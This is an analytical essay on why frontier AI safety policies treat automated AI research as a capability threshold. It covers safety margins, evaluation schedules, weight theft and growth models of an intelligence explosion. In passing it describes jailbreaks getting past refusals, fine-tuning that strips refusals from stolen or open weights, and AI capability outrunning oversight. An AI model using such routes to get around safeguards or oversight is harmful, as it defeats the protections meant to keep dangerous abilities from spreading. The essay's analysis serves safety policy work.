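# Why automated AI research is treated as a capability threshold in frontier safety policies

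## How safety policies use capability thresholds

Several AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which set rules for testing their most capable models for severe risks and for safeguarding those models. Most of these policies include capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One such threshold concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, with little or no human labour.

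AI research and development involves finding better ways to train models, writing code, testing ideas in small experiments, gathering or generating data, and committing many chips to a training run that may last for weeks. Language models already do parts of this work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that builds tests of dangerous capabilities, mentions generating training data, general programming, and designing reward functions (the rules that score a model's outputs during training). Full automation would go much further. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) sets the threshold at AI that can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company, or their equivalent, for a similar total cost.

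### If a model can do this, then that must be in place

At its core, a frontier safety policy is a developer's promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will hold back release or further training until certain safeguards are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) contains a four-part worked example for CBRN risk, the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

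A capability threshold starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. For example, a person with the right training could make some chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without especially scarce materials. Few people have that training, and very few of them want to use it to make weapons. A model that could advise a novice as well as a human expert does would remove the need for training for everyone with access to the model.

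The threshold defines the level of ability at which this account applies. In the Carnegie example, the novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant experience. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this novice a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. These numbers are illustrative, and company policies are usually vaguer. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

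The next step is to test the model. The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give one group of determined novices a laboratory and the model, give a second group the laboratory and a search engine, and count how many in each group produced a weapon. A developer can approximate this with a harmless pathogen that poses similar technical problems, but doing so is slow and expensive. It can also have a human expert advise novices over a chat channel in place of the model, then put the novices' questions to a real model to see whether its answers match the expert's. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology.

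The last part is the safeguard, which applies once a model is over the threshold. The developer may offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting the advice, and must store it securely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor keep such a model, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

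Capability thresholds are attractive partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same rule. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), argues that people who think the dangerous capabilities are far off or imaginary should expect the policy to require no interventions, and that if they are wrong, the response is already planned. This works only if tests can detect whether a model has those capabilities.

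### The argument from inability

A developer can release a model below the threshold with light safeguards. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, and users usually get around the refusals by "jailbreaking" the model. This matters little if the model couldn't help build a weapon anyway. Painter calls this an "inability argument", and said in early 2025 that developers' safety cases relied on it. They were claiming that their models did not have dangerous abilities, or did not have them reliably enough, rather than that safeguards contained those abilities.

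To show that a model is below a capability threshold, a developer needs an upper bound, a justified claim that the model's ability in some area is no higher than a stated level. A failed test is not enough, because a model can fail if the prompt was poor, it lacked a tool, or it refused to try. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies writing their first policy, contains two conditions for a test that could support an upper bound. The task must be a prerequisite for the dangerous ability, so that a model unable to do the task very likely lacks that ability too. The model must also be robustly unable to do the task, even when someone with full access to the model tries hard to make it succeed.

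The reasoning is sound if the task is a real prerequisite and the model fails at it even with help. For example, advising a novice on a weapon takes a working knowledge of laboratory protocols, so a model that can't answer questions about protocols, however hard testers try to help it, can't be the adviser. But a task that looks like a prerequisite may turn out to be avoidable, and the model may fail only because the testers didn't try hard enough. Painter's more basic complaint is that company reports easily become exploratory descriptions of what a model can do. To find a bound, testers would have to give the model increasingly hard tasks until it began to fail, and then argue that the failures matter.

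Easy tests also become less informative as models improve. A model that does badly on a biology quiz is probably far from replacing a biologist, but a good score doesn't show whether a model is close. The model may also have memorised similar questions from its training data. Karnofsky therefore proposes that developers work out in advance the hardest tests they could in principle run within about a year, which he calls limit evals. For example, a developer could test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. If the model passes, the developer has no practical way left to show that it is below the threshold, and Karnofsky thinks they should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model is above it.

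Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A tester may retrain the model so that it stops refusing, train it further on the task in question, let it run code and search the web, or set several copies to work together, because an attacker might do the same. In the policy that METR surveyed, Anthropic tells its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the model are possible, and so to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. Elicitation makes a model's failure on a test more informative but not conclusive, since someone may find a better method later. In its own policy, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, but an argument that a model is below a threshold needs a ceiling.

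Developers deal with the difference by leaving a safety margin, a gap between a model's tested ability and the threshold. In practice they act when the tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present. According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a margin should allow for improvements made after the test and for ability that the testers failed to draw out, among other uncertainties. Write *a* for the ability found in testing, *e* for what elicitation missed, *g* for the growth before the next test, and *T* for the threshold. The developer then needs

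*a* + *e* + *g* < *T*.

Nobody can measure these things on one scale, so the formula only keeps the parts separate, but it does show that only *a* comes from a measurement. The other two are estimates, and *g* is an estimate of how fast AI will improve.

The retesting schedule is meant to keep *g* small. In METR's template, a developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute measures training scale by combining computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The Anthropic policy that METR surveyed had similar triggers. The six-month rule exists because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model after its main training. Anthropic used calendar time to account for this because it had no better measure. Both triggers assume that capabilities can't grow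 too much between tests.

By the summer of 2025, the argument from inability was already weakening for biological weapons. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took the precautionary view that their model (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively) might have reached the threshold for helping novices, and added safeguards accordingly. They hadn't shown that the models could provide this help, but they could no longer rule it out with enough confidence, which is sufficient to require safeguards under an if-then policy. Developers still need the argument from inability after that point, because policies often have a second, higher threshold. Anthropic's covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A developer whose model may have passed the first threshold needs both working safeguards against novices and a new upper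 bound on the model's capabilities to show that it is below the second.

### Why theft of the weights undoes the safeguards

All the protections on a released product depend on the developer keeping control of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's own servers, so they don't affect a stolen copy run elsewhere. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them, and the Carnegie Endowment cites researchers who did this cheaply to Meta's Llama 2. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't rely on refusals.

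Policies pair capability thresholds with levels of security. Many companies use a scale from the American research institute RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to how capable an attacker the developer could stop. Painter says the lowest levels correspond roughly to ordinary commercial practice. According to METR, SL3 protects against most malicious actors and against insiders, SL4 against the standard operations of the world's leading cyber organisations, and SL5 against their top-priority operations. Painter adds that people dispute whether a company can hold off a determined state at all, or for how long.

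### Where the policies came from

METR, then named ARC Evals, worked out the idea in 2023 with advisers including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling, or delay the release of new models, whenever the company's ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later and set out what a good policy should cover: limits, protections, evaluations, the response if a model passes a limit, and a way for outsiders to check. METR presented these policies as a first step that companies could take by themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies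 by the middle of 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework that includes a method for setting and assessing thresholds.

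By December 2025, METR had compared twelve published safety policies, nine of which include capability thresholds. It found that the three most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. Six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list automated AI research in some form. When Meta tests for other dangers, it considers whether automated research might raise a model's abilities there, but it doesn't treat automated research as a threat in its own right.

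Automated AI research became a capability threshold rather late. In 2023 METR mentioned it only in passing, as an example of a capability for which adequate protection might require major advances in basic science. Painter recalls that the early policies left it out and that some referred instead to models copying themselves across the internet. By 2025 he had come to see automated research as the more important turning point because it makes the pace of further progress hard to bound. Companies seldom asked him why they should test for it, but they often asked whether a biology test measured any real increase in risk or whether they could afford the security requirements.

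Of the three dangers in its template, METR attaches the strictest security to automated AI research, even though the harm is less obvious than with the other two. A pandemic kills people, and an attack on a power grid cuts off hospitals. A model that finds a better way to train its successor has not yet hurt anyone, and it has done what its developer is in business to do.

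## Why self-improvement undermines a limit on other capabilities

A model that can do AI research can improve other models' abilities, including abilities that its developer tested for and did not find. Companies list automated AI research beside biological weapons and cyberattacks mainly because it makes their tests a less reliable basis for treating a model as harmless in other areas.

### The argument in four steps

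1. A developer applies light safeguards against a danger, such as CBRN risk, because tests support an upper bound on the model's ability in that area.
2. The bound holds for the tools and training methods known at the time of the test, plus a safety margin for later improvements.
3. A model that can do AI research can produce improvements that exceed the margin, that come sooner than the developer assumed, or that go in a direction nobody measured.
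4. So the tests on such a model no longer rule out the danger, and the light safeguards lose their justification.

Step 1 is the argument from inability, and the other steps matter only where a developer still relies on that argument. For a model that already has safeguards against misuse by novices, such as Claude Opus 4, the developer still relies on it for the higher CBRN threshold and for any danger that its safeguards don't yet cover.

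Company policies state step 2 fairly openly. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) counted a model as dangerous if it already had a listed ability, or could gain it through further training and better tools for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Testers had to use the best techniques they knew. Their assessment did not cover improvements that cost more or relied on techniques nobody had found yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) drops the 1 percent figure and requires the company to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or better prompts. A technique is widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without large custom infrastructure or confidential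 information.

A model that can do AI research makes both parts of that wording harder to rely on. It may produce the surprising advances itself. It also makes more techniques widely accessible, because a group that could never hire a machine-learning team can have the model do that work.

For step 3, it helps to go back to the formula for the safety margin, *a* + *e* + *g* < *T*. The natural guide for estimating *e* (what testers missed) and *g* (growth before the next test) is what human researchers have achieved in the past. Now let *r* stand for the model's ability to do AI research. A model with a high *r* can find better tools and prompts for itself, which raises *e*, and can train a better version of itself, which raises *g*. The condition becomes

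*a* + *e*(*r*) + *g*(*r*) < *T*.

A biology test gives almost no information about *r*. Two models with the same poor biology score could warrant different conclusions if only one is a competent AI researcher. A developer therefore needs a separate test of AI research ability, even if biological weapons are its only concern.

Effective compute tracks broad progress, for instance on coding and science, so it can miss gains in a single field. A research agent could collect specialised data and train a model narrowly on it. The model's ability in that field might then rise a long way while effective compute barely changed, and no new test would be required.

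An upper bound on a model's other capabilities can fail without recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each system builds a better one. One round of improvement is enough if it uses up the margin built into the bound. The bound fails if the developer can't rule out a large gain, even if it doesn't expect one.

### Who made the argument

The idea is as old as the policies. Anthropic's first policy ended with early guesses about a future safety level, one of which was a model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme. Anthropic explained that such a programme would be much more likely to build systems that were dangerous in the other ways on its list, such as a model that had become the main source of national security risk in cyberattacks or biological weapons. A week later, METR mentioned in passing that automating AI research could quickly lead to a situation in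 which AI might cause human extinction, and that a policy might respond with an indefinite pause.

Anthropic turned the guess into a threshold in October 2024. The reason, according to the change log in its later policy, is that AI systems that significantly advance AI development could lead to progress so rapid and unpredictable that the company can't evaluate and address the new risks in time. If tests come too late, a developer may not know that it needs safeguards.

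The fullest early account came two months later from Karnofsky, who calls capability thresholds "tripwires". He wanted a tripwire to rest on a plausible threat model, to call for safeguards hard enough to need advance preparation, and to involve very high potential damage. As a rough standard, he looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. For biological weapons he could point to the trillions of dollars lost in the COVID-19 pandemic. He had no comparable figure for automated research, and he describes the most extreme risks from it as speculative and highly debatable. (He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

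Karnofsky includes automated AI research among his tripwires mainly because it could create a feedback loop. The top teams working on frontier models probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each in 2024. An AI model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, which could make progress far faster. He thinks AI might then become vastly better than people at the tasks behind the other tripwires, including weapons development, cyberattacks and persuasion, and at research in robotics and military technology. Training methods would also change quickly, which could make models more likely to develop dangerous goals. A company or country with a lead of a few months might end up with vastly more capable systems than anyone else. Because these risks could appear together, he suggests preparing for a wide range of them, including some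 that now seem far-off, before a model crosses the tripwire.

Karnofsky would give priority to testing AI's skill at AI research even if the feedback loop turned out not to be a risk, because that skill would also be an early sign of skill at research in general. AI research is probably the first kind of research that AI will do well, since developers are working towards it, experiments give quick results and little of the work needs physical presence.

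By 2025, several companies had given similar reasons. In the policies that METR collected, Amazon is concerned that automated research could speed up the development of models with greater CBRN and cyber risks. Magic, which builds coding models, refers to the unsafe spread or enhancement of other dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind to the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful models. METR summarizes the concern as a risk that AI capabilities might grow or spread faster than anyone could put oversight and safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that automated AI research alone could speed up progress until every other threat on the company's list, and more, develops very quickly.

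The main claim in these texts is that dangers may arrive before the safeguards do. The four-step version is a reconstruction, and it makes a stronger claim about evidence, which is that once today's model can do AI research, its failing a biology test is no longer a good reason for light safeguards. The companies come closest to this in a footnote to Anthropic's 2025 policy. There, Anthropic's margin allows for the possibility that someone modifies a model through the company's fine-tuning products, or steals it in the months after testing, and then uses it to create a model over a threshold.

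### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer tests a model on a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as weapons work. Novices follow the model's advice, an experiment fails, and the model can't identify the cause, even after the testers give it better tools and train it further. The developer concludes that the model is below the CBRN threshold and gives it light safeguards, but the model is also very good at AI research.

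The company's staff use the model to help develop its successor. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. The biology result still holds for the old model, but it is weak evidence about the successor, which may well be able to explain the failed experiment. If the successor is finished before the testers are ready to evaluate it, the company has a model to which no bound applies, and may already be using it to build another.

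Anthropic's first policy covered what to do if a model turned out to have passed the next safety level during training. Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. This rule only works if someone notices that the model has passed the level. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises the concern that a safety policy's usual procedures break down when AI progress is very fast. Staff have less time to explore each model, so they are more likely to miss a danger that they don't explicitly test for. Outside reviewers need a quicker process for approving important decisions. An employee who sees the company ignoring its own policy may not have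 time to raise the alarm.

This setting is still the easiest to manage, because the developer decides when to train the successor and can refuse to use it until the tests are finished. But the developer gives up more by waiting when progress is fast.

Now suppose that someone steals the model, which the developer stored with modest security because it failed the biology test. The thief removes the refusals, runs many copies, and has them look for ways to improve the model's weak areas. Nobody retests the stolen copy, and the developer can't recall it. A margin meant to last until the next scheduled test is much too short, because the thief can keep working as long as the work yields improvements. Anthropic acknowledges that these later effects are very hard to estimate given the current state of research. Karnofsky describes a state-backed programme that starts far behind, steals a leading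 model, and quickly catches up. It might pull ahead if it spends more on automated research than its rivals or takes less care over safety. To guard against theft, the level of security has to depend on the model's research ability as well as its biology score.

A customer can get around such a limit without the model's weights. One way is to fine-tune the model through the developer's service, where the developer can at least inspect the training data. The other is to have the model improve a different model, perhaps one that anybody can download, on the customer's own machines. Those requests would look like ordinary programming and data work, so a filter designed to catch questions about pathogens would not flag them. The improved model might be able to advise a novice on a weapon, and it would run outside the original developer's control.

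In the customer's case, the upper bound on the developer's model remains true, because the model never gains the ability to help build a weapon. But it doesn't follow that releasing the model adds little to the risk of someone building one. Better security would not help, because the customer never has access to the weights. The developer would have to restrict or monitor help with AI research, which most people want for good reasons.

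### How long a margin lasts

Under its first policy, Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. It tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The sixfold safety margin was larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue during testing.

The following calculation is an illustration. It combines that sixfold margin with a later estimate by Anthropic that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If progress runs at *k* times this rate, a margin of size *M* lasts

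*t* = ln *M* / (*k* ln 35) years.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so yearly growth of 35-fold becomes 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold. Anthropic defines doubling the same way in its 2026 policy.

| Rate of progress | Sixfold margin lasts | Fourfold test trigger comes after | Time left to finish the tests | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-fold a year | 6 months | 4.7 months | 6 weeks | 6-fold |
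| Twice that rate | 3 months | 2.3 months | 3 weeks | 35-fold |
| Five times that rate | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 days | about 7,000-fold |

The fourfold trigger requires a test after the same amount of improvement, however quickly a model improves. With a calendar trigger, faster progress means more improvement between tests. At the historical rate, testing every six months allows roughly a sixfold gain between tests, which is about the size of the margin. At twice that rate, it allows a 35-fold gain.

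The time needed for testing doesn't shrink as progress speeds up, either. The 2025 policy says that testing and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month. At the historical rate of progress, a developer that keeps training has about six weeks between the trigger and the end of the margin. A month is no longer enough once progress exceeds about 1.4 times that rate. At twice the rate, the developer has three weeks, so the model would use up the margin before testing finished. At five times the rate, effective compute would grow more than fourfold during the month, and the next round of tests would be due before the first had finished.

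These speeds are harder to reach than the table may suggest, because a factor of about four in the 35-fold yearly growth comes from using more computing power, which automated research would not directly accelerate. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, software would have to improve about 1.6 times as fast as before to reach the break-even point, about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate, and nearly eight times as fast to reach the last row. Forethought treats threefold faster software progress as dangerous and would have a developer pause at twofold unless strong protections were in place. The month-long test would fall behind before software progress reached either level.

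A developer could respond by testing more often. Anthropic tried a three-month schedule under its first policy, then changed to six months. It explains that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. AI might speed up some of this work, such as writing questions or checking transcripts. But it can't do much to shorten a study in which human novices spend weeks in a laboratory, and developers need these slow studies once models pass the easy tests.

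The adaptive trigger can also miss gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which the calendar trigger then has to cover. These gains don't need a new large training run, and an automated AI researcher could probably produce many of them. So the calendar trigger, which doesn't keep pace with faster progress, has to cover some of the gains most likely to speed up.

The other obvious response is to use a larger margin, which is similar to Meta's approach of counting automated research when it tests for other dangers. The developer would have to estimate how much larger the margin should be. Anthropic gave up its fixed sixfold margin in 2024, when people still did nearly all the research, because the science of evaluation could not justify a precise figure.

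### Objections

The simplest objection is that a developer can still test any fixed set of weights. Being good at AI research doesn't make a model more dangerous in itself, and if the model builds a successor, the developer can test that too. The objection is right about a careful developer, who can restore the limit on other capabilities by waiting to use the successor until it has been tested. The argument about self-improvement therefore supports a rule against using untested models at least as well as it supports heavy safeguards on tested ones. But the objection doesn't cover a thief or a customer who uses the model to build a successor, because they have no reason to test it and no duty to publish the results.

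Testing fixed weights is also less conclusive than it sounds. Anthropic said in its first policy that nobody could establish an upper bound on a generative model's capabilities. Developers usually move on to a new model long before they have tried everything with the last one. Tests can also become too easy to find a model's limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for "at least" 16 hours, a lower bound that was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR was testing long tasks, not biology, but the same problem occurs in any field where models improve faster than people can write harder tests.

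This suggests a different objection, that the argument proves too much. Human researchers improve models all the time and publish their methods, which a thief or a customer can read. If later improvement undermines an upper bound on a model's capabilities, every such bound was already unsound before any model could do research.

The best reply is that the difference is one of degree. A margin depends on an estimate of how fast capabilities will improve, and developers made that estimate assuming that humans would do the research. This was reasonable because a few thousand specialists, most of them employed by a handful of companies, did the work at a pace that people could observe. Automated research might change the pace and would also change who has access to specialist expertise. A weakness of this reply is that it makes the argument depend on how large the change is. If automated research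 made progress only 20 percent faster, the procedures in the table would still work for the developer, and the case for a separate threshold would rest on the risks of theft and of misuse by customers.

Computing power and data also limit how far a model can improve itself. An automated AI researcher needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. A developer has them, and a state might, but a small terrorist group doesn't. The first CBRN threshold is worrying because of small groups, since a state can already hire biologists. An actor with the computing power to run an automated research programme but no access to a competent biologist would be unusual.

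The compute barrier is real but may not last. Forethought is most worried about rapid software progress without additional computing power, because better algorithms and data are hard to measure or control. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been halving every year. If progress became three times as fast, that requirement would halve every four months and fall to an eighth within a year. The small group doesn't have to do this research itself, because it can wait until a company or a state has done it and someone publishes, leaks or steals the result. The risk that novices gain access is therefore indirect and slower to arrive, though the delay might be only a year or two.

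Weapons work also takes laboratory skill. A person has to notice that a culture looks wrong, or repeat a step until it works, and better code may not teach a model to help with that. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and a model can't generate the results of experiments that nobody has done. Karnofsky argues that AI research should come first because it has fast feedback and involves little physical work, which is also a reason to expect biology to lag behind it. Other barriers, such as restrictions on ordering synthetic DNA, would remain however good the model became.

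This is the strongest objection for biological weapons, and it may mean that a large gain in effective compute brings only a small gain in the ability to guide a novice. But it doesn't restore the limit by itself. The threshold concerns advice, and a human expert advising over a video call isn't in the laboratory either. Nobody has measured how far better reasoning can make up for missing practical data, so a developer relying on the laboratory barrier needs evidence that it would hold for a much better model. The old test doesn't provide this, since the old model may have failed for lack of reasoning. The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program is computer work with quick feedback, and an AI researcher's skills carry over to it directly.

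### When the worry applies

The objections narrow the worry that self-improvement makes tests worthless. It applies when AI could improve dangerous abilities with little human help, faster than the people responsible for defences can respond, and using computing power that someone might actually have.

The delay between the appearance of a new danger and an adequate defence is sometimes called the adaptation lag. Governments have to recognise the threat, and then someone has to pass rules, screen orders, patch software or stockpile medicines. The level of danger depends on these defences as well as on the model's abilities. Anthropic's first policy accordingly allowed that a model might later need fewer protections if defences against biological or cyber risks improved. Society may be roughly ready for an ability that arrives over three years, but if the same ability arrives in three months,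 many of those defences will not exist, even though the model is no more capable.

Proliferation makes the lag more dangerous. While only one developer has the improved model, that developer can restrict access and give defenders a head start. Once several actors have such a model, or the method for making one, the least careful of them decides how people can use it. The model or method can spread through theft, publication, or a customer repeating the work elsewhere.

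The condition on computing power is necessary because, with unlimited chips and time, almost any model could contribute to building a dangerous one. One proposed limit is 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. At the 2018–2024 growth rate, training compute would take a little over three years to increase that much. The limit is generous, since only the largest companies and a few states could approach it, but it excludes models that could improve themselves only through trial and error that needs more compute than the limit allows.

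Under these conditions, the argument clearly applies to the developer's own use of the model if research speeds up enough, because the developer has the chips and the successor may arrive before the tests are complete. It also applies to theft by a well-funded state, but mostly not to theft by a small group, unless the group can rent a great deal of computing power or efficiency improvements make that unnecessary. How far it applies to customers depends on their budgets. The argument therefore supports strong security against states and strict control over internal use more firmly than limits on ordinary customers.

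All of this depends on how much automated research would speed up progress. CSET finds no consensus among experts on whether progress would accelerate or level off, and adds that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. This uncertainty doesn't show that acceleration is likely, but it makes it harder for a developer to justify keeping light safeguards, because the argument from inability requires the developer to rule acceleration out.

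## Whether automating research would make AI progress much faster

If AI took over a company's research, progress would probably jump at first because much more work would be going into it. Progress might then keep speeding up, as each improvement gave the company more or better AI researchers, or slow down again as the good ideas ran out. Most of the published debate is about what happens after the jump, but the jump also matters for safety tests, since even a short burst of progress could be too fast for the tests to keep up.

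Automation could give AI companies far more research labor than they have now. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the number of tokens (short chunks of text) OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number a model generates when doing a human researcher's day of work, about 500,000. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's models.

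Twenty million researchers would be unlikely to make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand, because they would duplicate each other's work, wait for the same chips, and use up the easy improvements.

### The feedback loop

Most work on the subject uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it treats software as a single quantity that research improves:

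*dA/dt* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of the software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed set of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers.
- *dA/dt* is how fast *A* rises over time *t*.
- *L* is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, human or AI.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from adding effort at any one moment. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
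- β (beta) is how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β). With a fixed human staff, *L* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows unless the company keeps hiring. But if AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, better software lets those chips run more researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate increases if λ is greater than β and decreases if λ is smaller.

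Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Here *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, not the research ability in the safety-margin formula. If software doubles more than once, each round of improvement provides more than enough research effort for the next.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages from three fields of AI research, which makes *r* about 1.39. Software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace. Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next one takes 76 percent as long. Swapping the values of λ and β lowers *r* to about 0.72, which is below 1, and each doubling then takes 31 percent longer than the last.

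| | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 3 years 3 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 3 years 4 months | 12 and a half years |

By the end of the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what took a year at the start now takes about five weeks. None of the three cases includes an initial jump.

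*r* determines whether progress speeds up, while λ and β separately determine how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. With the same *r* and a more commonly assumed λ of 0.6, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of a year and a half.

In the model, software also becomes infinitely good in a finite time if *r* stays above 1. But a given set of chips can only do so much, so *r* must fall as software approaches that limit. An *r* above 1 today therefore means that progress would accelerate for a while.

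### Estimates of *r*

If research effort and software have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Both are hard to measure.

The best data come from computer chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it improves the program's rating. Epoch converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. This gave an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be 1. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate. Estimates for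 the US economy as a whole are only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the returns to software research look unusually high.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also published by Epoch, measured effort by counting research papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They don't put much trust in these estimates because, for example, work on language models borrows heavily from computer vision, but the count for language models leaves out vision papers. They also tried dividing the growth of software by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget. This gave a figure just under 1, but it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from academics.

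Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from a figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it five times. It doubles the figure to 2.8 because efficiency gains also let a developer train more capable models, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. It lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy gains. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 because some of the remaining ideas will be used up by 2030. Without the first adjustment, the same steps would end at about 0.6. Forethought therefore uses a wide range and describes the exercise as speculative.

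The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He objects that in the standard model, enough first-year students can always replace a brilliant researcher. His model separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip yields on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, because humans slow down the remaining tasks if capability stops improving, and a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more work if efficiency does.

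Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07 by comparing a roughly 2.5-fold yearly gain with 2.4-fold yearly growth in laboratory staff. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, by combining the length of the tasks that AI can complete with the way research work divides into short and long tasks. Both figures exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations reflect only the spread of the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined.

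| Source | Basis | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Several of these figures use the same data on computer vision, so they are less independent than they look. They also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some software improvements help only in large training runs, so part of what looks like better software may be the effect of more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such improvements might account for much of the measured gain, and that better data may matter more than better algorithms.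 If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than it is in the table. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after training, and a much smarter AI researcher may contribute more than any number of ordinary ones. Neither I nor a developer can be confident from this evidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

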